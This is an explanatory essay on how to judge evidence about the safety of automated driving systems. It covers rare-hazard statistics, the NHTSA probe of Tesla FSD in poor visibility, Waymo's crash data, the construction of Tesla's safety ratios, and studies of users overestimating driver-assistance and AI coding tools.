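Real hazards are a mixture of common and rare ones, so early testing removes a larger share of the risk than it does in the first example. That early progress can mislead people. Suppose one common hazard causes half of the failures and 500 rare kinds cause the rest. Fixing the problems found in the first 10,000 trips would cut the failure rate by about half. Fixing those found in the next 10,000 would cut it by only another 1%. A team that expected a second halving would badly overestimate the safety of the car it was about to release.

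The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, can help distinguish these situations. It puts the chance that the next trip brings a failure of an unseen kind at

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of trips so far)

To see why this works, take a kind of failure with probability *p* per trip. The chance that it appears exactly once in *n* trips is *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). Dividing by *n* gives *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), the chance that it doesn't appear in the first *n* − 1 trips and then appears on the next one. Adding up over every kind shows that the expected number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by *n*, equals the chance that the next trip reveals a new kind, even if we don't know how many kinds exist.

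In the example with a thousand hazards, ten kinds appear once each in 10,000 trips, so the estimate is 10/10,000, or 1 in 1,000. The true figure, after those ten have appeared, is 0.99 in 1,000. In the example with a single hazard, one kind appears ten times and none appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero. The car fails ten times in 10,000 trips in both examples, so a buyer or regulator needs a list of the failures sorted by kind to tell them apart.

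Sorting the failures requires judgement, however. If engineers file one failure from sun glare and one from fog together as "poor visibility", they have seen one kind of failure twice. Filing them separately gives two kinds seen once each, which raises the estimate. The estimate also assumes that future trips will be like past ones, and it measures how often new failures will occur, not how much harm they will do.

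### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that relies only on cameras to detect the road. Glare, fog and airborne dust can impair the cameras' view, and Tesla designed the software to detect this and warn the driver. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of about 2.4 million cars after Tesla reported four crashes in such conditions. Krisher (2024) reported for the Associated Press that one of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

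NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine incidents as of March 2026, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either did not recognize that the cameras' view was poor or did not alert the driver until immediately before the impact. The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla filed its report on it in June 2024 and began work on an update to the detection software the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it.

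NHTSA also found that limits in Tesla's data and labelling had prevented a uniform search for such crashes, so the true number may be higher. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage of investigation, covering more than 3 million cars. Marquette (2026) explains in *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode* that if the agency finds a safety defect and Tesla doesn't recall the cars, a panel would consider whether to force a recall.

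NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions on 2 July 2026, with answers due by 12 August. Among other things, the agency asked why Tesla had changed its degraded-visibility alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). News coverage since September mentions neither a recall nor an end to the investigation, so the case appears to still be open.

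Nine incidents among millions of cars don't give a failure rate, because calculating one also requires the number of miles driven. NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode but not for mileage in fog or glare, so even a complete answer would leave the failure rate in poor visibility unknown.

The letter also asks Tesla whether some of its advertising is accurate. One post said that the company's global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". The mileage gives this argument some support. At that rate, the fleet drives about 200 million miles a day, so it would meet a once-in-a-billion-miles hazard about every five days.

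But Tesla can correct a failure only if it notices it. With a Level 2 system, an attentive driver often takes over before anything happens, and the company then has to use its data to work out why. The data problems NHTSA described show that Tesla could not reliably identify even crashes. Billions of miles had also not been enough to remove failures in glare and fog, which the letter calls "relatively common" and which most drivers meet every year.

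### Ways to need fewer trials

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't show in time that a driverless car is safe, and called for other methods to supplement it, including simulation and tests of particular scenarios. These methods can greatly reduce the number of real trials needed, but each replaces some of the missing evidence with an assumption.

Simulation is the cheapest way to accumulate miles. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulated road network in which other road users behave much like real ones, including by occasionally making dangerous mistakes. In about 6,000 test runs, the planning component of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program, crashed about once every 240 miles. The human rate given in the paper is one crash per 540,000 miles, more than 2,000 times lower. A difference that large would hold unless the simulator were extremely unrealistic, but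 a simulator would need to be extremely realistic to show that a car is 20% safer than a human driver.

A simulation also can't reveal failures in parts of the system that it leaves out. *TeraSim* gave Autoware the true positions of all surrounding objects and the true state of the traffic lights. The test could find bad decisions, but not a camera blinded by the sun, the kind of failure NHTSA is investigating at Tesla.

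Near misses and minor collisions happen much more often than deaths, so their rates become clear sooner. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reported that 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in low-severity events. Drawing conclusions about deaths from such data requires assuming that the ratio of minor to fatal events is about the same for the new system as for human drivers. A very cautious car might have many gentle bumps and few deaths, while one that usually brakes well but sometimes fails to see a stopped vehicle might have few bumps and relatively many deaths. In the additional crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's answers, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. If the driver had swerved in time, the software might not have logged a near miss.

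Targeted testing creates a rare hazard on purpose. Suppose dense fog occurs on one trip in 10,000, and a car passes 1,000 staged fog tests without a failure. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate in fog, or 3 fog failures per 10 million ordinary trips. Without staging, reaching the same bound would take 10 million trips without a failure. This assumes that staged fog is like real fog and that engineers know how common fog is. Most importantly, engineers must have thought to test for fog, so targeted testing works best for rare hazards they already know about.

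In another form of targeted testing, Waymo simulated fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids the mistakes that kill people today, but it can't show how often the software makes fatal mistakes that a human wouldn't.

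Developers usually have some prior knowledge, which can lower the bound considerably. Winkler and colleagues consider a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and the new one has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old rate. But suppose experts had expected the new agent to be about as safe as the old one, and had given a 95% chance that its risk was below 0.75%. Combining this belief with the 167 patients who had no serious reaction lowers the bound to 0.11%.

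That gain depends on how similar the two products are. A new contrast agent may be chemically close to the old one, and a small software update may be close to the previous release. A new kind of AI system has no such predecessor, and its makers' optimism is a poor substitute for one. No neutral starting point avoids the problem either. In the same example, several standard ways of expressing complete ignorance gave bounds ranging from almost zero to 1.8%. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof instead of trials, can rule out some software failures entirely, but only those that engineers have described precisely.

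### Waymo's evidence on crashes and deaths

Evidence about a new system accumulates for common events first, as it did for Waymo's Level 4 cars, which carry passengers without a human driver. In their first million driverless miles, the cars had two collisions of the kind drivers usually report to the police, according to Waymo (2023). After 7.1 million miles, the company's researchers found that the cars had an 80% lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers. After 56.7 million miles, the researchers could divide the crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes both studies.

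The table shows roughly how many events human drivers would have had over the same distances. The first two event columns use the human benchmark rates that Waymo published for its cities in 2026, and the last uses the national death rate from the RAND report.

| Driverless miles | Injury crashes | Crashes with serious injury or death | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | 27 | 1.5 | 0.08 |
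| 56.7 million | 214 | 12 | 0.6 |
| 271.3 million (through June 2026) | 1,023 | 57 | 3 |

After 7.1 million miles, Waymo's data already showed a large reduction in injury crashes but revealed little about serious injuries. By June 2026, the evidence on serious injuries was strong too. Waymo's cars had been in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than expected, and 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. Evidence on rarer types of crash is still limited. Waymo's cars had nine head-on collisions that set off an airbag, compared with a predicted 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

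An early count of zero can also overstate Waymo's safety. In Atlanta, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles without a serious-injury crash, which its page shows as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and a car no safer than they are would have a 15% chance of having none. In insurance data, a study of 3.8 million miles found no injury claims against Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a smaller but still impressive reduction of 92% after 25.3 million miles.

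Most of these studies come from Waymo or its partners, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, independently analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than human drivers. In Austin, where Waymo had only recently started, its crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was too small to support a firm conclusion. IIHS could not calculate rates for other robotaxi companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

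The transport writer David Zipper's January 2026 essay, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, remains correct about deaths but is now too sceptical about injuries on the city streets where Waymo operates. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, which it reports only together with serious injuries. It argues that its cars avoid the main causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding and drunk driving. The large drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely, but this inference, like those from near-miss data, assumes that less severe and more severe outcomes fall together. The comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds.

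Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation, but that distance is enough only for a fleet with no deaths. If Waymo's true death rate is 80% below the national rate that RAND used, the company would need about 580 million miles for an 87% chance of showing that its rate is lower by any amount. Its total grew by about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, it would reach 580 million around the end of 2027, if all the software releases along the way can count as one driver.

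## How driver-assistance safety statistics are built

A safety figure can be misleading even when the fleet has driven billions of miles. When a company says its system is "ten times safer than a human", it usually means that the system has one-tenth as many crashes per mile as human drivers, or 90% fewer. Seven times safer means 86% fewer, and twice as safe means 50% fewer.

A comparison of crash rates is fair only if both sides count the same kind of crash, in similar cars, on similar roads, with similar drivers. Whoever is counting also needs reports of nearly all the crashes, as well as exposure data, meaning the number of miles driven. General Motors, for example, claims that drivers using its Super Cruise system have covered 700 million hands-free miles without an at-fault crash. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, points out that at-fault crashes are only some of all crashes,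 so GM's count of zero can't be compared with a rival's total.

The mix of roads can create a large difference by itself. Suppose a driver-assistance system and human drivers are equally safe on every road, with 0.5 crashes per million miles on highways and 2.0 in cities. The system does 80% of its miles on highways, while humans do 40%:

- System: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.8 crashes per million miles
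- Humans: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.4 crashes per million miles

The system appears 43% safer (1 − 0.8/1.4), although switching it on would prevent no crashes. Comparing highways with highways and cities with cities removes this apparent benefit.

### Tesla's changing ratio

In July 2025, Tesla's chief financial officer said that a car using Full Self-Driving (FSD) was "10x safer". At the time, Tesla's quarterly reports combined FSD with Autopilot, its simpler system for highways. Fortune (2026) puts the figure for the third quarter of 2025 at one crash per 6.36 million miles. Including Autopilot made the number look better because crashes are rarer on highways.

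When Tesla began reporting FSD separately in November 2025, its claim changed to seven times fewer major collisions. A year later the company was claiming nine times fewer, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post by a critic of the company.

### Airbags and tow trucks

Tesla's side of the ratio counts a collision as major if it sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. For the human side, Tesla counts vehicles in crashes where at least one vehicle was towed away. That group is much broader, because many impacts disable a car without setting off an airbag.

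Reuters (2026) investigated Tesla's statistics in May 2026 and asked Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, to redo the calculation using airbag crashes for both sides of the comparison. The factor of ten fell to about three. Two other researchers checked his work and agreed. Benedetti added that even this did not show FSD to be three times safer, because the comparison had other flaws.

Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, but it gives a reason for the choice in its published method. Tesla considered three federal data sources. One covers all crashes reported to the police, about 72% of which involve only property damage, and another covers only fatal crashes. Tesla judged that the third, which covers crashes with a towed vehicle, came closest to its own definition of a major collision. This is a reasonable way to choose among the three, but it doesn't explain why Tesla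 used every crash in the third source when, as Reuters found, the same data identify the crashes in which airbags deployed.

The tow-truck figure also affects Tesla's other claims. The federal sources don't separate highways from other roads in the way Tesla does, so the company took the ratio between the two from its own manually driven cars and applied it to the national average. It estimated the national rate of minor collisions in the same way. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page advertises seven times fewer major and minor collisions, but the two figures aren't independent. If the national rate of major collisions is three times too high, the estimated rate of minor ones is too.

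Unreported crashes bias the comparison against Tesla. The company notes that drivers never report an estimated 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police, whereas its cars report crashes automatically. This makes human drivers look safer than they are, though the effect is probably smaller for crashes serious enough to need a tow truck.

Tesla has also used its ratio to estimate that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year in the United States. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* reports that Tesla sent this figure to Swedish regulators. The estimate assumes that FSD-equipped Teslas replace every American vehicle, including motorcycles and freight trucks.

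### New cars and old ones

In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA about the Reuters findings (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They objected, among other things, that Tesla compares its cars with the whole American fleet. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, and most carmakers have added automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings in the years between.

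Tesla's own figures suggest how much this matters. The first baseline in this table is the US average of one major collision per 660,000 miles, from Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). The other baselines come from adding up the crash counts and mileage for North America from January to October 2025 in Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, a collection of safety evidence.

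| FSD compared with | Baseline, major collisions per million miles | With FSD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's estimate of the US average | 1.52 | 0.20 | 7.6 |
| Old Teslas without active safety features, driven manually | 1.18 | 0.20 | 5.9 |
| Teslas with active safety features, driven manually | 0.51 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| The same cars, adjusted to FSD's mix of roads | 0.39 | 0.20 | 2.0 |

When a person is driving, the older Teslas have 2.3 times as many major collisions per mile as the newer ones. Differences between their owners may explain some of that gap, but most of the advantage in the first row does not come from FSD.

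The last row corrects for road mix. Highways made up 63% of FSD's miles, compared with 46% of the miles people drove themselves in newer Teslas. At their own crash rates on each of the dashboard's four classes of road, those drivers would have had about 752 major collisions over FSD's 1.9 billion miles, compared with 382 for cars using FSD. That is a ratio of about 2. With that many crashes, chance could move it only within a range of about 1.8 to 2.2, so luck matters much less here than it does for deaths.

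The corrections to the headline figure overlap, so applying each in turn would overcorrect. Dividing seven by about three for the airbags, and again by 2.3 for the age of the cars, would give a ratio of about one, which would suggest that FSD makes no difference to safety. The comparison among Teslas needs neither correction, because it counts airbag crashes on both sides and leaves out the oldest cars. Tesla rightly calls this the most direct and valid comparison, so it is odd that the company advertises the much larger ratio.

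Koopman made the same comparison for highways in November 2025 and got a ratio of 1.8. He still concluded that Tesla's report showed nothing useful about FSD's safety, which was fair given how little detail it contained. The dashboard is more informative, but several of his objections also apply to the factor of two.

### Crashes that drop out of the count

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. NHTSA requires companies to report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. If a car using FSD drifts toward a barrier, the driver grabs the wheel, and the car spins and hits something eight seconds later, Tesla would count that as a crash in manual driving.

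Tesla says its five-second window allows for the time a driver needs to notice a hazard and take over. Koopman replies that people can take much longer when a danger is unexpected. But a 30-second window would also count crashes by drivers who switched FSD off long before anything went wrong. Tesla could settle the matter by publishing the counts for both windows.

The dashboard allows a rough check on how much the window could matter. Erasing the whole advantage in the last row of the table would take about 370 more major collisions, nearly as many as Tesla counted, between five and 30 seconds after FSD was last on. That seems unlikely, though fewer could still reduce the advantage noticeably.

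The senators also object that Tesla relies on its cars to report their own crashes over the mobile network. A violent crash can destroy the equipment that sends the report, and Koopman says he knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it never received data. The missing reports make Tesla look safer in comparisons with federal data, which don't depend on a car's transmitter. They affect comparisons among Teslas less, because the ratio would change only if crashes with FSD were more or less likely than others to destroy the transmitter.

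### When drivers switch it on

Drivers choose when to use FSD, and many turn such systems off in complicated traffic, according to research that Reuters cites. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet figures don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or driving difficulty. It describes the results as observational associations, not causal estimates.

Drivers' choice of when to use FSD could matter as much as the mix of roads. Suppose that on one class of road, 90% of miles are easy and have 0.5 crashes per million miles, while the other 10% are hard and have 5 per million. The average is 0.95. If drivers use FSD only on the easy miles, and it is as safe as they are there, its rate is 0.5 and it appears 1.9 times as safe as people who drive the full mix. That would explain almost all of the remaining advantage. But the example makes extreme assumptions, since the hard miles are ten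 times as dangerous and nobody uses FSD on them. The crashes in glare and fog that NHTSA is investigating show that some people do use it in bad conditions.

The cars and owners differ too. Koopman suggests that people who pay for FSD may be older, richer or more careful than other Tesla owners. The dashboard's FSD figures cover only cars with Hardware 4, one generation of Tesla's computer, while the manual-driving figures have no such limit, so the FSD cars are probably newer on average.

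Selection can also make a system look worse over time. Motorhead reports that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. At the dashboard's crash rates, that shift would raise FSD's overall crash rate by about 7% even if the software drove exactly as well as before. Motorhead argues that the system is deteriorating, based partly on a 186% rise in off-highway airbag crashes in a year, to 414 in the first nine months of 2026. But FSD use was also growing fast, so the increase doesn't by itself show that the crash rate rose.

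### The driver's part in the record

A Level 2 record reflects the car and driver together, so even a perfect comparison couldn't show how the car would do alone. On its dashboard, Tesla credits the low collision rates partly to drivers who take over when necessary.

Suppose one system makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, and its drivers catch 99.5% of them. A second makes one every 100,000 miles, but its drivers have grown less attentive and catch only 95%. If every uncaught mistake causes a crash, both systems crash once every 2 million miles. Without a driver, the first would crash 200 times as often and the second 20 times as often. Someone who sees only the crash record can't tell the two systems apart.

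In November 2025, Elon Musk told shareholders that Tesla "almost" felt comfortable letting people text and drive. He said the company would look closely at the safety statistics and allow it in the next month or two. But those statistics came from drivers whom Tesla required to watch the road, so they couldn't show what would happen if the same drivers were looking at their phones. Six months later, Reuters found that Tesla had still not allowed it.

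Driverless cars give more direct evidence. Motorhead reports that, up to September 2026, Tesla's robotaxis had 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles with nobody supervising from inside. That total isn't limited to airbag crashes, so it can't be compared with the rates in the table. The robotaxis also use a modified version of FSD, and remote operators were driving in five of their 43 total crashes, which include those with a safety monitor.

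### What insurance claims add

Insurance data can avoid the bias that arises when drivers use a system mainly on quiet roads, because insurers record a car's claims whether the system was on or off. A good study compares cars that have the system with otherwise identical cars that don't, and adjusts for the owners' ages and where they live.

Insurance evidence so far gives little support to large safety claims. Koopman cites the conclusion of IIHS, the insurers' research group, that systems like FSD are convenience features rather than safety features. He also notes that Teslas have a lackluster record for injury and medical claims in the group's tables. Those tables cover whole models, including cars whose owners never bought FSD, so they are better evidence about Teslas in general than about the software.

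A real benefit can also be hard to detect in insurance data. If a system halves crashes while it is on, and drivers use it for 30% of their miles, total crashes fall by about 15%, assuming those miles are as risky as the rest. In Tesla's 2025 data, FSD on Hardware 4 cars accounted for about 7% of the North American miles. Halving crashes on those miles would lower the fleet's total by at most 3.5%, which differences between owners could easily hide. FSD could therefore be preventing some crashes even if no savings are visible, but a lack of savings is evidence against the idea that buying FSD makes a car several times safer overall.

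### Why the federal reports can't settle it

Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required named companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems and more advanced automation. These include Level 2 crashes that hurt or killed someone or left a vehicle needing a tow, if the system was on within 30 seconds of impact. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, calculates that Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 reports, about 85% of the industry's total.

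The order doesn't collect mileage, so the crash counts alone can't show whether Tesla's crash rate is higher or lower than other companies'. If Tesla's cars drove 95% of all Level 2 miles, its crash rate would be about 70% lower than that of the other companies combined. If they drove 60%, its rate would be almost four times that of the other companies. When NHTSA first released the data in 2022, it warned that it had not adjusted them for miles driven or vehicles on the road, and that manufacturers hold that information.

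The reports are also uneven across companies. A company has to report a crash only if it learns of it, and NHTSA notes that a manufacturer may not hear of a Level 2 crash unless the owner gets in touch. Tesla's cars send data automatically, so Tesla may find crashes that a rival with simpler equipment would miss. A company with better monitoring can therefore have more reports even if its cars don't crash more often. NHTSA also warns that several reports may describe the same crash.

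Outsiders can't easily check what happened in Tesla's crashes. Lambert found that Tesla had redacted the description in 99.9% of its crash reports as confidential business information, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none of theirs.

NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for defects, not a way to compare companies. It works for that purpose because a few similar crashes can reveal a fault even without mileage data. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that problems arise when people use data collected for one purpose to answer a different question. It also points out that the company running the cars has the best information for evaluating them but has an interest in the result.

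Asking for mileage would be a modest change. In comments to NHTSA, IIHS has called for standardized reporting of miles traveled. The senators also want the number of vehicles, the type of road, the operating conditions, and the data and methods behind any public safety claim. They asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's claims. When Reuters asked NHTSA about those claims, the agency referred the questions to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment.

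### A fairer test

Waymo's method is a useful model. According to Reuters, the company compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities on specific kinds of crash, such as those that set off an airbag, and adjusts for the roads and neighbourhoods its cars use. A company that makes a Level 2 system should compare cars using it with recent cars of the same model and equipment, on the same roads, in the same weather and at the same time of day. It should also publish its crash counts and mileage so that outsiders can repeat the calculation.

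Even then, the drivers who use the system might be more careful than those who don't. A company could remove that problem by giving the feature free to randomly chosen owners and comparing all their crashes, with the system on or off, with those of owners who didn't get it. Tesla, which has more than three million cars in the United States, would need about 130,000 in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15% reduction in total crashes per car, assuming the major-collision rate of its newer cars.

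## Why users rate new tools too highly

Regular users overestimate new tools, just as people who have only read an advertised safety ratio do, even though regular users know how the tools behave on their own roads or in their own work. Some still overestimate them after many hours of practice.

### Names, advertisements and hands-free driving

IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems, roughly 200 for each. Drivers must supervise these systems at all times, but 53% of General Motors Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. Users of all three said they were more likely to do things like eat or text with the system on than when driving unassisted.

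IIHS thinks that marketing and design contributed to the differences. Television advertisements for Super Cruise showed drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song. The name "Autopilot" recalls the systems in airliners, while "Assist" suggests help for someone who is still driving. Names were probably not the main influence, though, because Autopilot users were not the most comfortable. Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, whereas the other two systems required hands on the wheel almost all the time. Experiencing an hour of smooth hands-free driving may persuade people more than a system's name does.

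Both the cars and their owners differed. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35, and both groups were mostly men, while ProPILOT owners were more evenly split between men and women. People who want a car that drives itself may also choose the one whose advertisements come closest to promising that. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024), the full account of the survey, warns that these differences limit how far the results generalize. The survey is good evidence that many regular users expected too much of their cars, but weak evidence about the cause. To isolate the effect of a name, researchers would have to give the same system different names and compare what people expect of it.

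Some of the 53% who were comfortable treating a car as self-driving may have known that the system could fail and looked away anyway. Those drivers would have relied on the system too much without overestimating it.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a later survey in which owners' answers could be checked against how their cars work. The researcher Alexandra Mueller showed 1,260 owners of Ford, General Motors, Nissan and Tesla vehicles a video of a driver steering gently from one side of the lane to the other, and asked what their own system would do. The Ford and Nissan systems keep helping to steer, while the General Motors and Tesla systems stop. Owners tended to say that theirs stayed on, even when it didn't. All of them used their systems regularly and could have learned the answer by nudging the wheel. This is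 a narrow mistake, but a driver who makes it may think the car is steering when neither the car nor the driver is.

The drivers' reported behaviour was more closely linked to the system's design than to their beliefs about it. Mueller also showed them a video of a car overtaking a weaving pickup and trailer in the next lane. Owners whose systems stay on when the driver steers were 48% less likely than the other owners to say they would keep driving hands-free. Mueller suggests that drivers avoid steering if it switches the system off, because repeatedly turning it back on is a nuisance.

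### When people stop checking

Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor an automatic system less closely after it has worked well for a long time. Some of this is sensible, since nobody can check everything and a good record is a reason to check less. But a user who checks less sees fewer of the system's failures, and can easily conclude that it fails less often than it does.

Suppose an AI tool makes a mistake in 2% of tasks. A user who carefully checks the first 50 has a 36% chance of finding no mistakes (0.98^50). By the rule of three, that clean record is compatible with an error rate of up to 6%, but it feels like proof that the tool works, so the user starts checking only one task in ten. Over the next 1,000 tasks, the tool makes about 20 mistakes and the user finds about two of them. Two mistakes in 1,000 tasks looks like an error rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the true figure.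 Dividing by the 100 tasks the user checked would give the right answer, but that requires keeping count of the checks. If the user instead goes by the lower figure and cuts back to one check in fifty, they will probably find no mistakes in the next 1,000 tasks.

Users overrate a tool less when its failures are easy to notice. If a program crashes or a customer complains, the user learns of the problem without looking for it, but the user may never notice a wrong number in the middle of a long summary. An attentive driver notices when a car's driving system passes too close to a cyclist, but a driver who is reading a text message may remember the same trip as uneventful.

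According to IIHS, earlier research has shown that partial automation makes it hard for drivers to stay engaged and tempts them to do other things. Its 2022 survey is consistent with this. Many drivers said they had needed to take over suddenly when the system did something unexpected, sometimes while they were doing something they weren't supposed to. About 40% of Super Cruise and Autopilot users said the system had switched off and refused to restart. Both systems do this when drivers ignore repeated warnings, though some of these users had confused a brief suspension with a lockout. But IIHS questioned each driver only once and relied on what drivers were willing to admit, so its surveys can't show that attention fades over months or that uneventful driving causes it to fade. Showing that would require following the same drivers from their first day with the system and recording where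 they look.

### Developers who thought they were faster

Researchers can measure misjudged time savings more directly by asking people how much time a tool saves and then timing the work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, did this at METR between February and June 2025. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

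The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts overestimated the time saving even more, although they had a detailed description of the study and were offered a small payment for accuracy. The average forecast was a 39% saving among 34 economists and a 38% saving among 54 machine-learning specialists.

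The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation with the actual times of 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. But they were wrong about whether AI would increase or decrease the total time.

One likely reason is that developers do each task only once, so they can't compare how long it takes with and without AI. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing requests, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken less tiring work for faster work, although the trial didn't test this.

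Overestimating the tools may itself have made the developers slower. They could choose not to use AI even when it was allowed, so anyone who had known it was slowing them down could have avoided most of the delay. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism among five likely contributors to the slowdown. The others are the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the projects' size and complexity, the AI's unreliable suggestions, and its lack of unwritten background knowledge.

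The evidence for the overestimate is stronger than the evidence for the slowdown. The confidence interval for the effect of AI ran from 2% to 39% more time, so the slowdown could have been negligible. But even at 2%, the developers, who believed AI had saved them 20% of their time, would have overestimated its benefit by 22 percentage points. METR said in August 2025 that it had considered leading with the overestimate for this reason, and because it expected the gap between belief and measurement to apply in more settings than the 19% slowdown.

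Despite the trial's result, people working on small or unfamiliar projects may have gained a lot from AI tools in 2025. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three company experiments, covering 4,867 developers in total, and found that access to an early code-completion tool raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of about 10 points. Less experienced developers gained more. Becker and colleagues fixed the list of tasks in advance because counts of finished work can also rise when people split their work into smaller pieces.

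### After the tools improved

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February, on more than 800 tasks:

| Developers and period | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the original developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
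| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include zero, so the figures alone don't prove that AI was saving time. METR still thought that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than its first trial had suggested, and that the new figures understated the benefit. More people were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One participant avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken.

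METR's view is reasonable, but part of the argument rests on developers' expectations, which its own first trial found unreliable. A developer who won't do a task without AI expects it to save a lot of time, but it may not. If AI only seemed to help with the tasks that developers held back, leaving them out would not have lowered the estimate. The stronger evidence is that the tools had changed, as agents that could work through a whole task on their own became common during 2025, and that the ten returning developers went from a measured slowdown to a probable gain.

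Their 18% is also close to the 20% that the original group believed it was saving months earlier. That estimate was far too high in spring 2025, but it may since have become roughly right without anyone revising it.

By then, however, people were reporting much larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent thought AI made their work three times as fast. That would cut the time a task takes by 67%, well above even the optimistic end of the interval for the returning developers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the respondents were different people with newer tools, and the trial had lost some of the tasks on which AI was thought to help most. But METR gives several reasons to suspect some of the answers were too high.

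A speedup can exaggerate a tool's benefit even when people report it accurately. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display in an hour instead of a week, but without AI they wouldn't have built it at all, because it wasn't worth a week of work. When METR asked how much AI increased the value of people's work instead of its speed, the median answers to three differently worded questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more of these questions. It could see public work from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

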